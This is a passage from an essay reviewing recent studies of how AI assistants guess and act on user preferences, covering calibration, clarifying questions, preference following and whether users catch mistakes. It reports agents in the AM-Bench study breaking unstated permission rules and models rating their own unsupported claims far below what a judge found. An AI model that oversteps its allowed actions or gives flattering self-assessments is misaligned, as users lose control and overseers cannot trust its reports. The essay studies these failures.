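There is little direct evidence on how well calibrated models are about users' preferences. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested models that predicted whether particular people would like or dislike comments in Luxembourgish, using the probability a model gave each answer as its confidence. A model with 8 billion parameters was more accurate than one with 3 billion but worse calibrated, so developers can't count on calibration to improve along with accuracy. Training on the task substantially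 reduced the calibration error and widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

The way researchers measure a model's confidence also matters, because a 20-point error is too large for an assistant that acts at 93 percent confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on general questions rather than preferences. The confidence that models stated in words had an average calibration error of 16 to 27 percentage points. Confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities, then corrected against known results, was off by only 3 to 11 points.

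In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) studied what models assume about users they barely know. They gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as an occupation and a hobby, then set tasks like choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Another model judged whether each claim about the person followed from the three facts. Between 35 and 49 percent of the claims did not, depending on the model. The share of unsupported claims was 27 percent for the most concrete tasks and 59 percent for the most imaginative.

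Those figures overstate the problem for everyday use, because describing a stranger's apartment requires making things up, and claims counted as unsupported even if they happened to be true. The models' reports on themselves are more worrying. Qwen3-8B classed 13 percent of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49 percent that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported the fewest unsupported claims tended to make the most, though with so few models the pattern could be chance. Self-checking was somewhat useful within a single model. Given one supported and one unsupported claim, the models would rank them correctly 58 to 83 percent of the time. That is accurate enough for choosing which assumptions to check first, but not for deciding which are safe to skip.

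### Do assistants ask at the right moments?

A model that recognizes an unclear request may still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, up to GPT-4.1, a set of questions that included many ambiguous ones, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized well over half of the ambiguous ones. When given just the question, even the model that asked most often requested clarification only about 5 percent of the time. This is defensible for film trivia, because a user who meant a different Annie can say so, but it would be a bad habit in an assistant that spends money.

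More reasoning doesn't seem to help models decide when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that standard reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when set to reason harder, apparently because they spent the effort on writing a better answer.

Newer agents do ask questions, but often about the wrong things. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and blurred or removed the goal, the background information or the rules about what the agent was allowed to do. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted the tasks in more than 20,000 runs. When the goal was unclear, their completion rate fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the rules were unclear, they completed almost as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that obeyed the rules fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimated that answering the agents'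 questions would have let them finish much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the rule-breaking.

In half of these runs nobody had mentioned the rule, so it is a little unfair to blame the agents for breaking it. Still, they did the reverse of what the threshold implies. They asked when they were stuck and could do little damage. Questions are most valuable when an agent could easily go ahead and might do something the user would never have allowed. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise found that clues about how far damage could spread only weakly affected what coding agents did with vague instructions. In terms of the formula, those agents gave too little weight to *L*.

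Developers can train agents to judge better when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 86 percent of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in 84 percent of all cases, vague and clear. But the second figure counts every wrong decision equally, so an agent could score well even if it asked about fonts but not about payments.

### Do models use what people tell them?

Asking doesn't help if the assistant later ignores the answer. Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, tested whether models follow preferences that users stated earlier in a conversation. Their test, PrefEval, pairs 3,000 preferences with later requests. For instance, a user says that she doesn't like jazz and later asks for things to do in New Orleans. The requests were chosen so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. After ten turns of unrelated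 conversation, most of the models followed the preference less than 10 percent of the time.

Here are the results on restaurants for the three most advanced models, with and without a sentence reminding them to consider what the user had said she liked:

| Model | 10 turns later | With a reminder | 300 turns later | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
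| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

After ten turns, the models could evidently find the preference but didn't apply it without a reminder. After 300 turns, only o1-preview could recover it when reminded. All three models date from 2024, and later ones may well do better on this test.

Assistants still have trouble with preferences that have changed. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. One of them likes philosophical questioning, becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct advice, but never says so. Models had to choose which of five replies the user would now prefer, and the best of 25 models was right 53 percent of the time. Everyday accuracy would be much higher, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five other models all got wrong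 without seeing the conversations. But when models erred, they chose the reply matching the outdated preference more often than if they had chosen evenly among the wrong replies.

Two newer models took a smaller test of 200 questions that included only the relevant conversations. GPT-6 Astra got 27 percent right and Gemini 4 Argon got 58 percent. When the user stated the change in one added sentence, the scores rose to 49 and 69 percent. An assistant could have prompted that sentence with a short question such as "Do you still want me to argue with you?"

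Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks to find out how often preferences change. Each participant rated six preferences that a planned event might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that movement is probably noise, because people rate their preferences inconsistently. Even so, a new job or a new baby is a good time for an assistant to check whether the user's preferences have changed.

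A model can also mention a preference without giving it much weight. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four models two patients' cases and added statements such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". The models reported taking the patient's values into account every time. Yet their ratings of how aggressive the recommended treatment was moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average on a scale from 1 to 5. That is 13 to 27 percent of the largest possible move. (Basu also gives a range of 3 to 7 percent, which doesn't fit the study's own index.)

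A small change in a model's advice isn't necessarily a mistake, since a patient with chest pain may need much the same tests whatever she values. The study covers only two cases, so it can't show how models treat patients in general. The direction of the changes is more informative than their size. When a patient's statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, Gemini 3 Pro's advice shifted the right way 63 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's always did. A sentence like "I've taken your wishes into account" isn't evidence that those wishes changed the advice.

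Models can also give preferences too much weight. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) took factual questions that models had already answered correctly and added a relevant preference, such as a liking for short answers. GPT-4.1 then got 5 percent of the questions wrong, and some small models got more than 20 percent wrong. The models would probably have made a few of these errors on a second attempt even without the added preference. Okite and colleagues reduced the errors by having one model answer the question first and another adapt the answer to the user.

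All of these failures lower *q* in the threshold formula, because *q* depends on what the assistant does with an answer as well as on whether the answer is true. Taken literally, the formula then implies that the assistant should ask less. It would be better to fix the assistant, for example by having it keep a list of what the user has told it and check each booking against the list before paying.

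### Will the user notice a wrong guess?

Acting first and relying on corrections works only if people spot the mistakes. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how well people do this with 180 participants. Each participant received three everyday tasks, such as arranging a dinner for friends or buying a smart lock, and a list of firm requirements. Two of the assistant's three answers each broke one requirement. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, which the assistant then followed.

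| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

It makes sense that participants accepted more of the correct answers, because those answers fitted their preferences better. But the questions also made people less careful. They were most likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault was in the part they had just discussed. In one case, the assistant asked whether the participant wanted to install the lock herself and respected her choice, but picked a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when she needed it within one. She could easily feel that installation was settled.

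This also weakens the case for acting first. In the earlier example, the penalty for a correction was 0.3 and the threshold was 67 percent, assuming the user would catch every mistake. Participants who had answered no questions pointed out the fault in only 38 percent of the faulty answers. If users caught wrong guesses about their preferences at the same rate, and the penalty for each missed one was 0.5, the threshold would be 90 percent. People may notice an unwanted jazz club more readily than a late delivery, so the true threshold could be lower. An assistant can make users more likely to catch a wrong guess by stating its assumptions next to the result, such as "I assumed you'd rather not leave before eight."

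People may also fail to check because they expect an AI to choose as they would. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make nine decisions with small sums at stake. The participants then predicted what an AI would choose on a user's behalf and earned a bonus if they came close. The AI was GPT-4o, which knew nothing about the user. These are three of the tasks:

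| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| How often to cooperate in a game that rewards betrayal | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine tasks, participants' average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected it to give about 3.5 more. This projection was about as strong as projection onto other people in a follow-up experiment, and experience with AI didn't noticeably reduce it.

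The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that people see less need to check the AI's choices. It doesn't show that they overlook bad ones, because participants made their predictions before seeing what the AI had done. In the paper's theoretical model, such users delegate too many decisions. A better AI can even leave them worse off, because they start delegating before it is good enough. Newer models may choose more as people do on average, but two users with opposite tastes could still each expect the assistant to share theirs.

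### Are preferences the right thing to predict?

All of this assumes that an assistant should try to give people what they prefer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences on the spot from their reasons and values, and these preferences change over time and differ between contexts. Some options may be impossible to rank. Preferences can also be objectionable, and adding up everybody's may produce something that nobody would accept as fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate these standards.

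Much of this is right, and the evidence on swapped answers and conflicting ratings supports the claim that preferences are constructed. But an assistant with a defined role still has to predict what people want. A good human assistant knows that her boss will want the earlier train and that the client will resent a Friday evening meeting. If she always got such things wrong, she would be bad at her job by anyone's standards. Zhi-Xuan also co-wrote Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' paper, whose assistant works by estimating what its user wants.

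Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both call for looking past the literal wording of a request to its likely purpose, and for asking when the request is seriously unclear. Neither sets a minimum probability for acting on a guess, and no single threshold would suit both ordering dinner and booking a plane ticket.

The role matters most when a correct guess wouldn't be enough. Suppose an assistant is 99 percent sure that its user's colleague would agree to swap shifts with her. By the formula, it could change the rota. A good assistant would ask him anyway, because the shift is his to give up. Changing it without asking would wrong him even if he was delighted, so representing this with an enormous *L* would misdescribe the problem.
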